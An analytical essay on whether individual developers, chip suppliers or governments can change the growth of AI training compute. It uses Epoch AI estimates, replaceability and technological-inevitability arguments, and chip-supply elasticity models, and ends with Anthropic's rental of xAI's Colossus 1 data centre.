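# Whether individual actors affect the growth of AI training compute

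## The growth of AI training compute and what it means to affect it

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to do this. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the largest scale of their time, have bought rapidly growing amounts of computing power. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

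Training compute has grown enormously, but people disagree about who could have made it grow faster or slower. If one developer had bought half as many chips, the largest models today might be smaller, or another company might have bought the rest and trained much the same models. Which of these is closer to the truth affects how much a developer's restraint would accomplish and whom a government would have to influence to change the pace.

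### Current growth rates

Most published figures on AI training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising roughly 10,000-fold in total. The growth began well before language models dominated the field. Epoch AI finds that training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4x a year since 2010.

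These rates are estimates, and data on recent models is sparse because developers now publish little about their largest training runs. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the post-2020 trend is 4x to 6x. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, but developers may well have finished larger ones without disclosing their size.

The supply of chips grows more slowly. The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips installed at a given time. Since chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's seventh-generation TPU chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. In these units, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down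 from roughly 6x in the surge of 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips appears in the sales figures. A November 2026 comparison listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives 2.6x as one year's growth in compute capacity.

The 2.5x rate describes new sales, and the stock has recently grown somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock about tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, since a delivered chip takes weeks or months to install. After a surge in sales, the stock can grow faster than sales for a while because it starts from a low base. For example, if sales in four successive years are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5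 units, sales grow 2.5x in each of the last two years, while the running total grows 3.1x and then 2.7x. If sales kept growing at 2.5x, the stock's growth would eventually slow to that rate.

### The factors of a training run

The largest runs have thus grown at about 5x a year while the stock has grown at between 2.5x and 3x. This is possible because a single run uses only a small part of the stock. Its training compute is a product of five factors:

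training compute = compute stock × developer's share of the stock × part of that share used for the run × length of the run × utilisation

Here the stock is measured in operations per second and the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training software achieves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes 40%.

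A single training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Developers also need chips for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models.

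The table below follows an imaginary developer over two years. It assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second.

| Factor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock (H100-equivalents) | 16 million | 40 million | 2.5x |
| Developer's share | 10% | 13.3% | 1.33x |
| Part of that share used for the run | 10% | 10% | 1x |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 140 days | 1.4x |
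| Utilisation | 40% | 44% | 1.1x |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 5.1x |

In this example, the world's stock of compute grows 2.5x and the imaginary developer's training run grows 5.1x. The growth rates are realistic. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in 2025 while the world's grew 3x, which raised OpenAI's share by a third. Epoch AI found from 38 frontier language models that run lengths have grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. The utilisation figure is the least certain, because Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, and the true growth may be close to zero.

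*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to all of the leading company's compute. Dean expected the stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year through 2027 and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5x a year, so that company's compute would grow about 3.4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew considerably faster than 2.25x in 2025, so Dean may have attributed too little of the growth to chip supply.

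Several of these factors have upper limits. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Very long training runs are a poor investment because chips and training methods improve in the meantime, so a developer that started later could overtake the earlier one. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Companies' shares of the stock also cannot grow indefinitely. If two companies together hold 20% of the stock and their holdings keep growing a third faster than the world's, they will hold about 80% within five years.

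Once the other factors stop rising, the largest run can grow no faster than the stock. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, so a developer could enlarge a run by using more of the machines it already had. This spare capacity is limited. For the next few years a developer can enlarge its own runs with little change in the stock, but after that, anyone who wants to sustain growth of 5x a year will have to change how many chips the world makes or how good they are.

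### More spending and better chips

Training compute can rise because developers spend more money or because each dollar buys more computing. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x a year, close to the observed 5x. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for one quarter.

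That split is rough, since the two series cover different years, and other estimates of spending are lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. This figure includes staff and energy, and spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers grew 1.9x a year. They attribute the gap between the two figures to the rising cost of researchers and to longer training runs, which use the same machine for more of its life. Even on these lower figures, spending accounts for the larger part of the growth.

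Chips improve in steps. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance.

Of the two sources of growth, a developer directly controls only its own spending, within the limits of its revenue and what its investors will fund. Better chips reach every buyer regardless of what any one developer does. At the recent rate of chip improvement, a developer that froze its chip budget could still buy about 50% more computing each year. It influences that improvement only indirectly, because chip companies use their sales revenue to pay for research.

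### Three quantities an actor might change

Affecting the growth of compute can mean changing the size of the largest training run, the size of the world's compute stock, or the date when someone first reaches a given scale. A decision may affect one of these and leave the others almost unchanged.

A developer has the most direct control over its own largest training run. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100x with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but it trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. The total stock of compute did not shrink as a result. Epoch AI points out that companies kept building data centres while training runs grew more slowly, which left more compute available relative to the size of a run and made a later jump easier.

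Compute can also change hands without changing the total. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal considerably increased Anthropic's share of the world's compute but did not immediately add any chips. Its effect over several years is harder to judge. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, which xAI was expanding at the time, so some of the money may pay for new chips.

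If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, multiplying it once by *k* brings every later milestone forward by ln *k* / ln *g* years. The largest training runs grow 5x a year, so a developer that makes the largest run twice as big reaches that size 5.2 months ahead of the trend, and one that makes it 10% bigger is about three weeks ahead. Adding 1% to a stock of compute that grows 2.5x a year brings later milestones forward by only four days, even though 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 was some 160,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest single data centre in Epoch AI's records held in September 2024.

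### One-time shifts and changes in the growth rate

The conversion into dates assumes that growth continues at the old rate after the change. If the largest run today has size *C*, the largest run in *t* years will have size *C* × *g*^*t*. A one-time shift changes *C* but not *g*, so permanently halving the size of the largest run would delay every later milestone by the same 5.2 months.

A lasting change in the growth rate alters *g*, and its effect compounds. Suppose growth fell from 5x to 4.5x a year. The largest run would be 10% smaller than it would otherwise have been after one year and 41% smaller after five. Developers would reach 100 times today's scale 2.4 months later and 10,000 times today's scale 4.8 months later. It would take more than six years for this delay to match the delay from the one-off halving, and it would keep growing after that.

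Some effects are temporary. If a developer buys next year's chips this year, total compute is higher for a year and then returns to its previous path.

These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. A fall from 5x to 4.5x is well within the interval of 4x to 6x that Epoch AI gives for the trend since 2020, so it would take years to detect in the record of training runs. Similarly, a burst of growth like that of 2023 may be the start of a new rate or a one-time jump followed by ordinary growth, and data from that year alone would not be enough to tell which.

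### Counterfactual effect and the actors involved

The counterfactual effect of a decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the actor chosen otherwise. This effect can be very different from the actor's share of compute. A developer that uses 10% of the world's compute has no effect on the total if other buyers would have taken the same chips, but its effect is well over 10% if its success attracted money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

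Nobody can observe what would have happened if the actor had chosen otherwise, so any estimate depends on evidence about how sellers, rivals and investors respond, and on a clear statement of the alternative. "Not training a large model" might mean never buying the chips, buying them a year later, or buying them on schedule and using them to serve customers. The last option makes the developer's largest training run smaller but doesn't change the total stock of chips. The effect also depends on the time span, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A decision made today mostly changes who uses the existing chips, and can change the total number of chips only later.

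Different kinds of actor control different factors of a training run. Developers decide how much of their compute goes into one run and how long it lasts, and their engineers try to raise utilisation. Developers also bid for a share of the world's stock of AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which decide how many data centres to build and for whom. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

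Chip designers, especially Nvidia, largely determine how much computing a dollar buys. Chip manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan and the memory maker SK Hynix in South Korea, determine how many chips there are to sell. Investors pay for purchases that revenue does not yet cover. Governments can restrict chip exports, subsidise factories, and grant or refuse permission to build data centres and power plants.

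People disagree about whether any one of these actors, and a single developer in particular, can change the trend. Some argue that so many well-funded developers are pushing towards larger runs that the choice of any one of them hardly matters. Others argue that manufacturers can make only so many chips in a given period, so most chips that one buyer gains are chips that another loses, and the total stays about the same. A third group disagrees with both, arguing that a developer's visible success with more compute prompts rivals to spend more, investors to fund those rivals and chip makers to expand, so the developer's effect on the trend can be larger than its own purchases.

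## The argument that many developers sustain the trend

According to this argument, one developer barely affects the trend because AI compute is spread across many companies. No developer uses more than a modest part of the world's total, and several companies are building at the largest scale, so the others could carry on if one dropped out. On this view, growth comes from conditions that all developers face, such as better chips, paying customers and willing investors, and would continue at nearly the same pace without any one developer.

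### Developers' shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. Together, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. A few months later, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gave an estimate for each of the five. The table shows these estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, and its last column divides each one by the 16 million that were probably running at the time.

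| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 4% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but likely users include smaller language-model companies, firms running models that anyone can download, and the recommender systems that choose adverts and social media posts. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and their frontier AI divisions probably get around half of that share.

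Outsiders cannot count a developer's chips, so Epoch AI estimates the number from other figures. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and calculated how much power each type of chip needs in a server. This gives roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.7 million in total. The interval accounts for rounding, a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, and uncertainty about how many of the newer, more efficient chips OpenAI had running. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and got a similar total of 1.64 million.

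The other estimates are mostly weaker. Anthropic's rests on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. For Google, Epoch AI started with the chips the company owned and guessed that DeepMind used a little under half of those in operation, though any share from a third to two thirds was plausible. The estimate of Meta's split between AI research and advertising is similarly rough. The figure for xAI is the firmest because its parent company, SpaceX, has disclosed chip counts for its main sites.

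The world total is uncertain too. If chips took two quarters to install instead of one, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and OpenAI's share was nearer 15%. Counting the servers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's compute by up to 25%. Even so, no developer comes close to a dominant share. The top of DeepMind's interval is about a fifth of the lower world total.

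The five developers' combined share is rising, though. Epoch AI estimates that their compute grew about 4.2x during 2025 while the world's roughly tripled. It has made no formal forecast for the end of 2026, but partial evidence suggests that the rise is continuing. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company's compute bill would reach $50 billion in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. By the middle of the year, xAI had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own use. If OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026 while the world's triples, OpenAI will end the year with between 14% and 15% of the total.

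These shares allow a first estimate of how much one developer could matter. Suppose that all of OpenAI's chips disappeared at the end of 2025, nobody replaced them and everything else went on as before. The world's stock would shrink by 11%. Since the stock grows at least 2.5x a year, it would reach any later size at most about six and a half weeks late. If the chips of all five developers disappeared, the delay would be a little over six months.

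But a small share does not prove a small effect, because the calculation holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. A developer's share of the stock is also a poor guide to the size of the largest training run, which is one company's project. If that company cancelled the run, the record would be the largest run by any other company.

### The succession of largest data centres

Data centres are easier to size than training runs, so they offer a way to check whether a runner-up is close behind. Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company statements to track the largest AI data centre since August 2024. The capacity of the largest data centre at any given time has grown about 3.3x a year, while the record has passed between five owners.

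| Date | Largest data centre | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
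| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

Epoch AI projected that New Carlisle would regain the record in June 2026 and that xAI's Colossus 2 would take it in July with 1.1 million. Epoch's September estimate of about 1.4 million for the two Colossus sites together fits that projection, since Colossus 1 accounts for about 280,000.

To test how replaceable each builder was, one can remove its site from the data and see when another site reached the same size. Without Prometheus, New Carlisle would have passed each of Meta's two records less than a month later. Without New Carlisle, the delays would have been two to four months. Colossus 1 was harder to replace. The next site to pass 100,000 H100-equivalents was a Microsoft data centre that OpenAI uses, in March 2025, six months after xAI, which is nearly one doubling time at the trend rate.

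The gaps therefore seem to have narrowed as more companies built at this scale. Epoch AI projected that three more sites, each with a different owner, would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in October and November 2026. However, Epoch AI's dates for record sites may be off by three months or more, which is as long as several of these gaps. Given the possible errors in the data, the growth rate could be anywhere from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

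Removing a site from the table also assumes that the other companies would still have built the same sites at the same pace. If xAI had never built Colossus 1, others might have bought its chips and finished their own sites sooner, or they might have built more slowly without a fast-moving newcomer to keep up with. The owners are also not fully independent of one another. Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, which now also rents Colossus 1, so two of the sites in the table share a customer. And a data centre's size sets only an upper limit on the training run that a developer can do there, because the owner may split the site among many uses.

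### EleutherAI's case for releasing a language model

Small organisations have used the replacement argument to defend what they do. In 2021 EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, was working on an open model similar to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had described the year before. Critics worried about the risks. EleutherAI answered that safety researchers needed access to such models and that withholding one would achieve little, because others already had them or soon would. It listed Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG, Switch Transformer, PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0, whose developers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Huawei. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated compute could build a model like GPT-3, almost anyone could, and that its own models were too far behind the frontier to add much to what AI could do.

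This argument is fairly convincing as a defence of EleutherAI's own release. The group had little money to spend on chips, and it was reproducing a kind of model that richer companies had already trained.

This reasoning does not apply to the leading company. EleutherAI attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release to the publication of OpenAI's paper, which had shown how simple such a model was to build. In its words, "The only secret was that it was possible." On that account, EleutherAI's own work mattered little because OpenAI had already had a large effect. EleutherAI accepted a similar limit on its own conduct, saying it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size because nobody could know what such a system might be capable of.

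Its list of rivals is also mixed evidence. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG came out before GPT-3, so both companies were clearly scaling up independently, though with much smaller models. The other four came after GPT-3 and may have been responses to it. EleutherAI cited OpenAI's estimate that OpenAI was at most about six months ahead of replications, but that is the time it takes to copy a published result. Rivals who had never seen the result might have needed longer.

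### Technological inevitability and Grace's reply

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue more broadly in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, regardless of who the developers are or what anyone chooses. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, so the conclusion suits their business.

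Barnett and colleagues argue that inventors often make the same discovery independently and at almost the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico, he found irrigation, cities on street grids, currency and professional armies, although the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues think AI follows the same pattern. By their estimate, enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

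Proponents of this argument concede that people can delay a technology. This matters a great deal for the growth of compute, because an actor affects the trend by making each scale arrive earlier or later, even if the same technology eventually arrives either way. In the GPT-4 example, there is a two-year gap between the possible date and the actual one. Frontier training runs grow about 5x a year, so that gap corresponds to a 25-fold difference in training compute.

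Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued against the idea that valuable technologies are unstoppable. Grace listed many that people had slowed out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and genetically modified food. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Progress can also stall when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. More generally, Grace objected that people treat any economic pressure as infinitely strong and any temporary delay as worthless.

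Grace also questioned whether rivals must race. In one of the essay's simple games, each of two players either builds a powerful AI, at a cost of 1, or holds back. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both players 10. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. The first player's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
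|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **Player holds back** | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is below 45%, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. If *p* is above 90%, holding back is always better. Between those values, a range that includes the 50% Grace used, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does, so a player who trusted the other to hold back would hold back too. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds aren't meaningful. But the game shows that the claim "someone else will build it anyway" depends on what the others believe about the danger and about each other.

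The strongest objection to Grace's historical examples is that restraint was easier in those cases than it would be with AI. Barnett and colleagues point out that countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because they had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts at control. Larger AI training runs seem more like nuclear weapons, since a developer can earn revenue from a better model within months.

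Another weakness, more important for the question of single actors, is that most of Grace's examples involve regulators, whole professions or widely shared norms, which restrained everyone in a field at once. Although they are good evidence that a society can slow a technology, they are weak evidence that one company can do so by stepping aside. Penicillin is the exception, since no rival took up Fleming's abandoned work for eleven years. But few people were looking, whereas at least five companies now have the money and motive to build the world's largest data centre.

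Critics of Barnett and colleagues have also stressed collective choice. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. Jan Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore how humanity might become better at acting as a single agent. Neither objection depends on one developer having much influence by acting alone.

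### Individual and joint effects

Several small effects can add up to a large one, though not necessarily in proportion. Suppose five developers each use 8 units of compute, and each could expand by up to 2 units to take over customers and funding a departing rival leaves behind.

| Developers that leave | Compute withdrawn | Compute the others add | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
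| 2 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A developer that expects to be the only one leaving is right to conclude that the total would not change. But if all five leave, the total falls by 40 units. Each departure after the first lowers the total by 10 units, more than the 8 that the developer originally used, because it also removes a company that could have filled the gap. A developer's effect therefore depends on how many others are leaving and how much spare capacity the rest have. In reality, the others might expand by buying the chips that the departing company gave up.

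In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture responded to Paul Christiano, who had argued that others would increasingly have adopted a training method he worked on, whatever safety researchers did. Conjecture answered that if every safety researcher reasoned that way, their small accelerations would quickly add up. Small increases in training compute add up too. Making the largest run 10% bigger brings later milestones forward by only about three weeks, but twenty such increases, compounded, bring them forward by 14 months.

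Conjecture also doubted that replacement was as reliable as Christiano assumed, because few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT and they faced little market pressure. This is plausible for the years before 2023 but less so now. Conjecture also claimed that a small early push has large effects later because progress is exponential. That is misleading, because although the gap in compute widens over time, the time gained stays at three weeks if the growth rate is constant.

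Many people inside the leading companies now accept that one company has little effect alone, so they want to act together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their argument as being that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player builds regardless of what the other does.

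The statement is limited evidence about replacement. The signatories know their competitors well, but they are predicting what rivals would do, and it is convenient for people who have not stopped to believe that stopping alone is pointless. However, they are also asking for means to slow their own employers, which would make little sense if they thought a joint slowdown would fail too. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on all frontier developers to agree on a common pace immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

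The same argument is made about countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's position that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Grace wrote in 2022 that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to slow AI, because it could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree.

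## The argument that fixed chip supply limits any buyer's effect

The second argument for small effects is that the supply of chips is limited. If a developer decides against a large order, other buyers can take those chips, and if it orders more, fewer are left for other buyers.

Chips that one buyer passes up might go to a bank or an advertising system, as long as someone is willing to pay for them. The argument therefore does not depend on rivals racing to train larger models, and it would apply even if only one company in the world wanted to build frontier models.

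### How an extra order displaces other buyers

Displacement, the part of an extra order that comes out of other buyers' purchases, usually happens through higher prices. Suppose chip factories are running at full capacity when a developer orders another 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sellers now have more orders than chips, so they raise prices until some buyers cut or postpone their purchases. If a seller keeps its price unchanged, the new order delays someone else's delivery instead.

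The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May 2026, and Epoch AI considers growth at OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. The increase shows that demand was growing faster than supply, but because chip production was rising too, it does not show how much of the two companies' growth came at others' expense.

Displaced buyers can still end up with more chips than they had before. Dean expected smaller American data centre owners to be "somewhat crowded out", with their share of the world's compute falling from 18% at the end of 2024 to 9% at the end of 2027. Over the same period, Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 8.5 million to 100 million H100-equivalents, so these owners' holdings would grow from about 1.5 million to 9 million. If they had kept their share, they would have had 18 million. Displacement would account for some of the 9 million difference,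 though Dean also thought that smaller owners had weaker incentives to expand.

### The share of an order met by new production

Output is never completely fixed, because a higher price gives manufacturers a reason to make more chips. How much of an extra order they meet with new production depends on the supply elasticity, *s*, and the demand elasticity, *d*. When the price rises by 1%, production rises by *s*% and purchases fall by *d*%.

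Suppose that manufacturers sell *Q* chips a year and one developer orders *X* more, a small amount compared with *Q*. The price rises by a fraction *p*, with these results:

- Manufacturers make *s* × *p* × *Q* more chips.
- Other buyers take *d* × *p* × *Q* fewer chips.
- The two amounts together must equal the order, so *X* = (*s* + *d*) × *p* × *Q*.

Dividing the first amount by the whole order gives the share that comes from new production:

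share from new production = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

The rest, *d* / (*s* + *d*), is displacement. The table applies these formulas to an order for 100,000 H100-equivalents in a market that sells 10 million a year. The elasticities are illustrative rather than estimated.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise | New production | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.25% | 0 | 100,000 |
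| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1% | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.36% | 71,000 | 29,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.3% | 67,000 | 33,000 |

If supply does not respond, the order adds nothing to the total. It adds 20,000 chips if the supply elasticity is 0.2, and about 71,000 if the elasticity is 2.

In the last row, supply responds as weakly as in the second, yet two thirds of the order comes from new production. The other buyers barely cut their purchases as the price rises, so it keeps rising until manufacturers find a way to make more. Large technology companies may behave like this if they would rather overpay than fall behind. Slow supply therefore makes one buyer's effect small only if other buyers are willing to buy less when the price rises.

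The formula also applies when a developer buys fewer chips. With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 0.8, cancelling an order for 100,000 chips lowers the price, so other buyers take 80,000 of them and manufacturers make 20,000 fewer. If the world's running stock of about 16 million chips grows 2.5x a year, losing 100,000 would delay later milestones by two and a half days, and losing 20,000 would delay them by half a day.

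The elasticities depend on the time allowed, since manufacturers can do little in a month but can build factories over several years. The same order might therefore mostly displace other buyers at first and mostly lead to new production later, if manufacturers expect the demand to last. The formula assumes that other buyers respond only to the price. If they see the order and decide they need more chips too, total demand rises by more than the order, and so does production.

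### Moving chips between uses

Training compute could still grow even if the stock of chips were fixed, because most of the world's AI chips are used for something other than frontier training. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That business includes running Gemini models for business customers and renting chips to other companies. Recommender systems used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025, by outside estimates.

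Moving a small part of such a fleet to training could have a large effect on the biggest training runs. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it switched a tenth of them from recommendations to a single 100-day training run, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, more than the largest known training run used.

In practice, this would be difficult and expensive. Meta's chips are spread over many sites, and a large training run needs very fast connections between them. Recommender systems also earn money. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI thinks such improvements could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to the company. Meta might still give that up if the rental price were high enough, or if it wanted badly enough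 to catch up in frontier AI.

The effect of an order on frontier AI therefore depends on who loses the chips. Suppose that, of the 80,000 displaced chips in the example, 50,000 would have run recommender systems and 30,000 would have gone to rival frontier developers. The world's stock grows by only 20,000, but frontier developers as a group gain 70,000. If all 80,000 had come from rivals, the group would have gained only 20,000. A buyer can thus have a small effect on total compute and a much larger one on the compute available for frontier models.

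### The rental of Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to xAI, another frontier developer. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI earlier in the year, also let Anthropic use part of Colossus 2, its newer site nearby. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, the *S-1/A*, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 chips across the two sites. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

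Anthropic needed the chips because demand had grown much faster than it expected. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei told developers that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80x in the first quarter, while the company had planned for 10x. A new data centre would have come too late. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Sean Cray, a Moody's analyst, who explains that SpaceX could charge a premium because customers needed computing power immediately.

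The deal's immediate effect depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. They might have trained Grok, xAI's own model. They might have stood partly idle, or SpaceX might have rented them to someone else.

SpaceX originally meant to use them for Grok. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the company planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1 and two other campuses together. The other campuses were more than 10 miles away, and ageing network equipment slowed the connections. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of chips. The chips in a training run have to stay synchronized, so faster ones wait for slower ones. SpaceX decided the site was worth more as a rental.

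By then Colossus 1 was probably doing little frontier training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' theoretical speed. At that rate, the site's 300,000 H100-equivalents would do about as much training as 80,000 running at the usual 40%. Mirae also reported that xAI had already moved its main training work to Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok-5 at the time of the prospectus.

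The 11% figure is second-hand and may not describe Colossus 1. SpaceX also had a reason to present the chips as spare, since it was trying to convince investors that renting them out would not hurt Grok. But Ludlow, whose account is less flattering, also says SpaceX was not fully using the site. The rental therefore probably reduced xAI's training only slightly in the short run. Anthropic could make better use of the same chips for inference, because serving separate user requests does not require synchronizing hundreds of thousands of chips. The rental therefore probably increased the amount of useful computing, even though the stock of chips stayed the same size.

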